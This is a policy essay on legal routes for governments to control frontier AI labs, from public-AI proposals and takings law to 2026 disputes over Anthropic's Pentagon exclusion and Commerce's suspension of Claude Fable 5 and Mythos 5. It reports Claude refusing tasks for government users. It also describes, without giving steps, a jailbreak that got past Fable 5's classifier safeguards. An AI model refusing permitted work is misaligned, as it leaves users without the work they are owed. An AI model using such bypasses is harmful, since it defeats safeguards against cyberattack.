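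Because the two labs rent most of their computing power, the government would have to keep paying the cloud companies or buy data centres from them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would remain private and could hire the labs' researchers who didn't want a pay cut. The plan might rescue useful products and expertise from bankruptcy, but it would put the most capable AI under public control only if those three companies failed too.

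Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, propose a public alternative that would exist alongside private AI. The federal government would build its own data centres, run its own cloud service on them, organise public data for training, develop models and hire the staff to do it. The private companies would keep what they have but would face rules like those for railroads and other utilities:

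- **Separation.** Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers would have to stay out of each other's business, just as the law once barred railroads from owning the companies whose goods they carried. Google, which does all three, would presumably have to break itself up.
- **Equal treatment.** Companies at each level would have to serve all customers on the same terms.
- **Limits on foreign ownership.** These would be stricter where national security was more at stake.

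Their main reason is independence. A government that can get AI only from a few companies has to accept their prices, and a company might withhold its products over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, who refused satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. They also think public employees in a classified facility should be the first to encounter any dangerous new abilities that AI develops. The government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples, they argue, and companies have a reason to release products too early.

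Existing public programmes are far smaller than this. The National AI Research Resource relies on companies to contribute much of the computing power it gives researchers. The Energy Department asked for $455 million for a new AI programme, about a fifteenth of the cost of the hardware for xAI's Colossus. Other countries are trying other arrangements, and Sitaraman and a colleague have since compared nine of them, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

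Altman has also suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and receive the profits from it. He wrote this in November 2025, the day after his finance chief said the US government could help attract investment by guaranteeing loans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Public ownership of data centres can benefit a company that needs someone else to pay for them.

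A public option would give voters some control over some AI, but no say in what private labs build. A person who objects to any company building superintelligence would still need regulation. Even full public ownership of the labs might not ensure public consent. If officials ran them in secret, the public would have no more say than it has now.

### Does the government have the expertise?

Sitaraman and Pascal hoped that the government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff". Drawing on experience in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, Lockwood (2024) replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* that no such people exist in AI. People with the right skills can earn far more at a company, and anyone the government trains will soon get better offers. He thinks talent will keep leaving until the government provides competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace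 that supports its best people.

He also argues that a separate public system would duplicate an enormous private one. The US government's supercomputing programmes have succeeded for decades by working closely with contractors. If the government regulated AI companies like utilities, they could move abroad, whereas an electricity company has to stay near its customers.

Lockwood works in the industry he is defending, but his point about pay is strong, especially against Schneier and Sanders's plan to cut researchers' pay and let those who object leave. It is much weaker against regulation, because a regulator needs only enough experts to check the labs' work, not to build a frontier model.

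He was less convincing in doubting that a successful technology company would ever withhold important products from the government over a political disagreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 makes this risk look more realistic than it did when he wrote.

### What would public ownership do to innovation and speech?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in June 2026 against both full nationalization and partial government stakes, such as the 50% that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He thinks competition shows what works because many companies can try different ideas and fail. A government that owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and methods to support, and companies would compete for officials' favour instead of for customers.

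His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it in the 1970s. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the only way to help passengers was to abolish it. AI companies could capture a regulator in the same way, and the largest might welcome rules that kept out new competitors. This is a reason to be careful with rules that the companies request.

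Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public research has produced many breakthroughs and that dominant companies often suppress innovation. They also point out that Bell Labs, which defenders of large technology companies like to cite, belonged to a heavily regulated telephone monopoly. Both sides have good examples, but we can't tell from them how well a government would run a frontier lab. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see slower innovation as an advantage.

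Money is a more immediate difficulty. Thierer notes that private investment has paid for America's lead in AI. That investment came to $285.9 billion in 2025, while Schneier and Sanders put all the research and development that Congress oversees at roughly $200 billion. A government that took over the labs would have to replace much of the private money or persuade investors to keep funding companies they no longer controlled.

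Thierer's warning about free speech is harder to dismiss. People increasingly get information from AI, and its owners can influence what it tells them. The Trump administration has taken special stakes in a dozen companies, and used its stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with a similar stake in an AI company could press it to change how its models answer political questions.

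Officials might not need a stake in a company to pressure it, though. Thierer also describes how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. The government doesn't own those broadcasters, so the example counts against any law that lets officials decide case by case which AI companies may operate, as well as against public ownership. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A fixed security standard with appeals to the courts would be harder to abuse than a licence that an official could revoke at will, but it would also be slower to update when the technology changed.

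### Can companies keep each other in check?

If one lab raises its prices, slants its answers or mistreats the government as a customer, customers can switch to another. Employees can leave too, and Lockwood notes that researchers who were unhappy with their employers' approach to safety founded new companies without help from the state. In Cotra's terms, each of several equally capable AI systems can also defend people against the others. A single public owner would remove all these alternatives.

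Competition is already a weaker check for chips than for models. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and some labs rent computing power from the same companies they compete with. The check would weaken further if one lab pulled far ahead, when people would need it most. Competition also doesn't protect outsiders from harm, because a lab that spends more on their safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. Rules that bind every lab could reduce that pressure while still letting customers and employees switch labs.

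## What powers could a government use to take control?

American officials have several legal ways to block an AI company's actions and a few disputed ways to compel it to act, but no established way to take ownership of it. The table lists the main federal powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | How fast | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Procurement law and each contract | The agency that is buying | Days to cancel, longer to negotiate | Breach of contract or of bidding rules |
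| Supply-chain exclusion from military systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Secretary of War (formerly of Defense) | Days | Whether the law covers the conduct, and constitutional claims |
| Supply-chain exclusion by any agency | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of the agency | Days, if urgent | The same, but only in one appeals court |
| Export licence letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | Immediately | Mainly constitutional claims and clear excess of authority |
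| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | President, or officials acting for him | Days to weeks | Whether the act allows the order, and constitutional claims |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | President | Immediately | Whether the act allows the measure, and constitutional claims |
| Taking ownership | An act of Congress, subject to the Fifth Amendment | Congress, then the president | Probably months | Legal authority, public use and price |

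### Refusing to buy

The government can set conditions on what it buys. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A lab that objects can turn the contract down. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. That is very little for a company reportedly valued at over $900 billion.

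Two statutes go further by letting officials exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" and stop other contractors from using its products in government work. Under one of them, section 4713, an agency head must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets a chance to respond before the exclusion, but the agency can act immediately if the need is urgent. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the decision, and can do so only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

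Section 3252 defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system, while section 4713 defines it as "any person" sabotaging a product or "otherwise manipulating" it. This difference proved decisive when Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Just Security, a law and policy forum, had doubted that section 3252 could cover a disagreement over contract terms, and in August a California court agreed. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

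The D.C. Circuit upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the company's motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). According to the National Law Review, the ruling could cover any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Anthropic has challenged the decision.

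An exclusion applies to work on federal contracts. It doesn't let officials change the model or stop its sale to the public, though some contractors may drop the product entirely because they can't tell where federal work ends. Court review is slow. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that Anthropic filed its lawsuits on March 9, and the appeals court ruled more than six months later.

### Requiring a licence

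The US Commerce Department usually publishes a rule when it wants companies to get a licence for an export. It can also require one company to get a licence for a particular export, without public consultation, by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. If Commerce then refuses the licence or never answers the application, the export is in effect banned.

Export controls apply inside the United States too, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. A single letter from the Commerce Department can therefore stop a lab's foreign researchers from working on the lab's own model. In June 2026, Commerce used an export directive to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable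 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Officials have a weaker legal basis for restricting customers who only use a model over the internet, because those customers never receive the weights. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment. The bill suggests that Commerce may not clearly have that power already. But existing controls can apply to equipment long after its sale. Under a rule that took effect in November, a data centre abroad may need a licence before it starts serving a large Chinese customer with chips it already has.

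A lab would find it hard to overturn an export letter in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that normally lets judges review whether an agency acted reasonably. The lab could still argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

### Ordering a company to supply

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War, and it contains three powers that matter for AI.

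- **Priority orders.** The government can move its order ahead of everyone else's. It uses this power regularly, including for software.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** A president can make a company accept a contract, and can decide how it distributes materials, services and facilities. Officials rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but have barely used the allocation power since.
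- **Information demands.** President Biden used these to make labs report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that the government has since rescinded.

A company that deliberately disobeys commits a crime, and its executives could face up to a year in prison.

Rozenshtein explains that the act's reach depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If the government demanded Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, it would argue that this is the same model on different terms, and that the act lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favours the government.

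An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA) regulations, a company can normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, though Commerce can direct otherwise. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge refused because Congress had not given the government that power. The DPA is a stronger legal basis than the law the FBI used. But if training a model is expression, forced retraining might violate the First Amendment, and no court has settled that question.

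The same reasoning applies to an order to hand over the weights. Most labs sell access to their best models and keep the weights to themselves, so the weights look like a product they don't offer. But some labs already place copies with cloud companies or on classified government networks, and officials could argue that they are demanding a similar arrangement. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government might have to pay for a copy even if the lab kept the original.

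Officials may only need to threaten to use the act. James Baker, a former military appeals judge quoted by Rozenshtein, notes that officials can sometimes get what they want because a company knows they might have the power. A company that fights an order would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days.

The compulsory powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave their expiry date as September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved it to December 11. President Trump signed the extensions act on September 2, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. If the final law kept the Senate's date, the powers will lapse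 on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in the autumn of 2025. A U.S. House bill (2026) would prevent presidents from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, but would allow one extension of up to 180 days.

### Emergency powers and the steel seizure

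The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president might use it to stop a lab from serving foreign customers, renting data centres overseas or accepting foreign investment. The act is poorly suited to taking over an American company, because it allows confiscation only of certain foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. It also exempts "informational materials", and a lab could argue that its model's answers qualify. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court has struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which suggests that judges will not accept every use of emergency powers.

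A president who seized a lab without permission from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, and Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

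Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already chosen other ways to deal with strikes.

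A president who seized a lab by executive order would probably be in the last group too. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. One seizure law from that period survives in the Selective Service Act, which lets a president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and whether it covers an AI model is untested.

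*Youngstown* wouldn't stop Congress from passing a law to nationalize the labs, and it might not fully protect a lab from an illegal seizure either. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, and the companies got their mills back. If officials held an AI lab for that long, they could copy its weights and learn its methods, and a court order to return the lab wouldn't erase what they had learned.

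### What a taking would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually fair market value, when it takes private property for public use. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies and "give them $20 and bus fare". Seizing them at that price would be illegal if they were worth much more.

Their owners believe the labs are worth far more. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With Anthropic at $900 billion, the two labs would cost $2.3 trillion, about twice the annual US defence budget. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* lists the 2027 defence bills at $1.07 trillion in the House and $1.14 trillion in the Senate. Anthropic is reportedly aiming for a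 $2 trillion valuation when it sells shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. That would raise the cost of both labs to about three times the defence budget.

The government could borrow the money and would own two valuable companies in return. But Congress would have to approve the spending, and shareholders could contest the price in court for years. Milder controls are much cheaper, since courts rarely make the government pay when a regulation merely lowers a company's value.

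The purchase might also not give the government what it wanted. Researchers could leave, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The government could also try to buy the competing labs at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but it would have to separate each one from a much larger business.

The two labs also rent most of their data centres, and the cloud companies might be able to end the leases if the labs changed owners. Taking the buildings might be easier than taking a lab. Where Congress has authorised the purchase of land, the government can gain title as soon as it files the court papers and deposits its estimate of the price, before the final amount is settled.

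### The railways and the atom

The United States has taken control of a whole private industry before. In December 1917, with trains backed up for miles outside the eastern ports, President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law in which Congress had authorised him to do so in wartime. The companies kept ownership, and a law of March 1918 guaranteed each of them its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government returned control to the companies in March 1920.

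The railway takeover is a poor model for controlling AI labs in an emergency, because a lab would be harder to value for compensation and harder to return intact. Past income is a fair guide to the value of a railway but a very poor guide to the value of an AI lab, whose investors are paying for profits they expect years from now. A railway is also much the same after two years of government control, while a lab's models would be obsolete unless the government had kept developing them. Even if the lab got its property back, it couldn't take back what officials had learned. AI researchers could also leave more easily than railway workers could, because they have many more employers to choose from.

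The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was permanent and went much further. It made a new civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also restricted information about making weapons or fissionable material, no matter who discovered it, until the commission declassified it. Private companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

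A similar law for AI would put frontier chips and data centres under state ownership and make the most important training methods secret. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since they are scarce and officials can count them. But the government had paid for the atomic bomb project and already owned most of what the 1946 act covered, so it had no trillion-dollar industry to compensate. Fissionable material had few civilian uses then, while the same AI chips serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users. Researchers around the world also already know a great deal about how to train large models. Even with the atomic bomb, secrecy worked for only a few years, because the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 with the help of spies.

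### Will control grow lever by lever?

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that full nationalization was unlikely. They expected the US government to respond to each new security worry with whatever combination of powers would address it. Their preliminary list had thirteen groups of such powers, including oversight of the labs, limits on customers and computing power, rules for staff, cybersecurity requirements and the purchase of shares. They expected this soft nationalization to blur the line between regulation and ownership.

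The US government might seek control over AI labs without owning them. American officials generally prefer private competition, and buying companies as large as Google or Nvidia would be extraordinarily difficult. Google and Meta have also closely integrated their AI labs with the rest of their businesses. Most importantly, the government wants only certain kinds of control. If it can protect model weights, keep technology from China and get AI for its armed forces without owning a lab, ownership would add little except expense and political trouble.

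Events since 2024 mostly support them. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that the government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. In 2026, it used procurement and export powers against Anthropic and threatened to use the DPA. It also asked labs to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, and OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports. Those last two steps were officially voluntary, but a company may not feel free to refuse if it knows the government can use export powers against it. No frontier lab has become state property.

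But control hasn't grown as steadily as Cheng and Katzke expected. The US government removed Biden's reporting requirements and allowed more chip sales to China. Cheng and Katzke also had in mind considered responses to new dangers, but Anthropic's exclusion began as a quarrel over contract terms.

Two years without nationalization is also a weak test, because the government hasn't yet acted as if superintelligence were close. Many of the obstacles Cheng and Katzke list are financial and political, and governments can overcome those quickly when they fear for their survival. If officials believed that one lab was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, $2.3 trillion might seem a reasonable price. Cheng and Katzke allow for this by treating full nationalization as a last resort. Their argument is convincing for the next few years of gradual progress but much less so for a sudden crisis.

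### What Europe and Britain can do

The European Union and the United Kingdom have far less power over labs based abroad, mainly because they control only access to their markets and what is on their territory. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a lab, test its models and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the labs. British ministers can block some takeovers on security grounds, which matters because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. In a grave emergency, they could also requisition property in the country, including data centres, under temporary regulations that Parliament must approve within a week. Neither the EU nor Britain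 could make a Californian company hand over weights stored in the United States. The Dutch government may have more influence over the labs' future than either, since it decides whether ASML can export the machines used to make the labs' chips.

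## What happened when the US government used its powers in 2026?

The US government used its legal powers against a frontier lab twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon excluded the company from military work because it wouldn't drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. In June, an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models for every customer worldwide. With the June order, officials showed that they could take a model off the market within hours without owning any part of the company. They didn't publish their evidence, and no judge reviewed the order before they withdrew it. By the autumn, the administration had turned to voluntary agreements.

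### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review. Its contract terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit describes such a weapon as one in which Claude could identify a target, decide that the situation met the conditions for an attack, and launch the strike.

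When Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced the company to supply Claude on his terms, but he eventually excluded it as a supply-chain risk. The threat and the exclusion are hard to reconcile, since the threat implied that the armed forces needed Claude and the exclusion implied that they shouldn't use it at all. Hegseth's defenders could answer that he wanted a dependable supplier and excluded Anthropic because he couldn't depend on it.

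Hegseth and President Trump announced the decision on social media on February 27. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Four days later, Hegseth signed a formal determination. He found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and that the matter was too urgent to hear from Anthropic first. The department then allowed 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems, which is a long time for an emergency, although replacing software in military systems is slow.

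The government's main argument was that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later said it would reassure troops that companies could not interfere in the chain of command, MeriTalk reports. The department also had some evidence that Claude might be unreliable, since the model had refused tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way abroad. According to Asianet Newsable, an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the mission, and defense officials feared that the company might disable its software while lives depended on it.

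Anthropic could reply that it had been open about its limits, which were already in its contract when the Pentagon asked it to relax them. It also resolved the refusals that officials complained about, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it.

A commander has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order during an attack. But the Pentagon could have dealt with much of that risk by ending the contract and buying from another company. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the department announced agreements in May with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks. The exclusion went further by stopping contractors from using Claude in their defense work. That restriction makes sense if Claude is part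 of a missile-defense system, but much less sense if a contractor's staff use it to summarise documents.

### Two courts, opposite rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and won in one. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case. Lin made her final ruling in Anthropic's favour on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25.

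The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the same officials had acted. Lin found that they had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The majority in Washington found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal measures.

The appeals court's majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract limits by training them into Claude, so the department could reasonably worry that a defense system might "fail to engage". The court did not require proof that Claude had failed in combat. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and that it did not cover an American company that openly built safety limits into its product.

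The opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that include 149 former judges, retired military officers, and even employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Only one brief supported the government. The number of briefs doesn't show who was right about the law. Alan Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act is among the most detailed, filed one of the briefs supporting Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer of the dispute.

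Lin's injunction is now permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but it doesn't affect the exclusion that the appeals court upheld. Contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work unless Anthropic wins its further challenge, so the government needed to win only one of the two cases. The government's 180-day period for removing Claude had ended around the beginning of September, weeks before the appeals court ruled.

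The exclusion did not cripple Anthropic. By June, a funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A smaller supplier that depended on defense contracts might not survive the same treatment, so it would have more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework for cooperation between the government and the labs, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic says it had spent weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

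The order concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

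Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

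The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models that night for everyone, including American customers. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says he gave no details of that concern in the letter, and that officials offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model's safeguards don't stop it from answering. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, and the government had learned of their report.

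### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government had reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards prevent Fable 5's users from getting that ability. If Amazon's technique had unlocked all of that ability, foreign intelligence services could have used it to break into American systems. Officials could restore access to a model later, but they couldn't undo a successful attack. Anthropic had also emphasised the danger in its own publicity. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic shouldn't be surprised that officials believed it after it kept calling its product a weapon.

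But the technique seems to have unlocked very little. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If this is right, a Chinese spy agency could have got the same help from Kimi, a Chinese model.

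Anthropic attributes the result to how its safeguards work. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check users' requests and the model's answers. The company sets them to block many harmless requests too, so a trick that gets past them usually unlocks something harmless. It thinks Amazon's technique did no more than that. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, would be far more serious, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

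These are the company's own tests, and it had a lot to gain from a mild result. Anthropic says that Commerce Department testers at CAISI examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evidence that the jailbreak was worse than Anthropic claims. Officials could not have known all this on the first evening, so a pause of a few days to investigate would have been reasonable, but it is harder to see why the public had to wait until July.

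Part of the problem was that neither side had a standard for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would take, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score very low on what it adds. A government could use a similar scale to decide when to act. It would need its own testers, though, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

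### The terms for switching them back on

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick partly restored access on June 26. According to Reddie (2026), Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

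In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on release procedures for these and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research.

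The company had trained a new classifier as well, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also more often blocks harmless requests from people writing or fixing code.

The government therefore gained a say over Anthropic's future releases without buying shares in the company. The promises did not come from a statute, and they did not bind other labs. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law that applies equally to every frontier developer.

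OpenAI's case shows that officials could get similar results without an order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, on the day of the partial return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. It did so at the government's request, two weeks after its main competitor lost two products.

### What happened to foreign users

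Foreign users had no say in these decisions. The June 12 order cut off cyber defenders in allied countries who had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. The organisations cleared on June 26 were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). British companies therefore remained cut off, although a British engineer at an approved American company could use the model again. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

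Fable 5 became available again everywhere on July 1, but Mythos 5 did not, even though the Commerce Department no longer required a licence for it. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to its international partners, so the government continued to influence who could use the model after its legal order had ended.

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defense work. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out that the government was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the ban to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. If they do, they could help China build the technology that the ban was meant to keep from it.

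The episode gives allied governments a reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off. Most have no frontier lab of their own, so they may have to choose between American models they could lose overnight and weaker open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

### Could anyone have stopped the order?

Congress asked questions but did not intervene. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what legal authority he was using. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public before controlling the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, replied at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

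No court ruled on the order before Commerce withdrew it. That left open whether using a model from abroad counts as an export, a question Harvard Law Review describes as unsettled. Just Security noted at the time that the government hadn't published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on June 16.

The table compares how long officials and judges took.

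| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's letter, June 12 | Shutdown of both models worldwide | Hours |
| Trump and Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Formal exclusion, March 3 | 4 days |
| Commerce's letter, June 12 | End of the export controls, June 30 | 18 days |
| Anthropic's lawsuits, March 9 | Judge Lin's final ruling, August 27 | 171 days |
| Anthropic's lawsuits, March 9 | D.C. Circuit's ruling, September 25 | 200 days |

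Aschenbrenner argued that ordinary regulation would be too slow for superintelligence and that the government would need its own project. The June order is evidence against his claim about speed, because officials used a 2018 law to stop the sale of a frontier model in one evening. But the order stopped only distribution. Anthropic's American employees could still use both models and work on the next ones, so it would not have prevented a lab from building something dangerous internally.

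The table also shows how much the state's speed depended on the lack of review. If a judge had needed to approve the order first, Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models, and the shutdown might never have happened. In a real emergency, though, a hearing might take longer than the government could safely wait. As a compromise, officials could act at once, but their order would expire within days unless they persuaded a judge to extend it.

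Amazon's report set off the June order. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, sells access to Claude and develops its own AI models, so it had several interests in the matter. There is no evidence that Amazon asked for or wanted a ban, and it was right to report the weakness. But a competitor could report a weakness to damage a rival, especially if the government acted before checking whether other models had it too.

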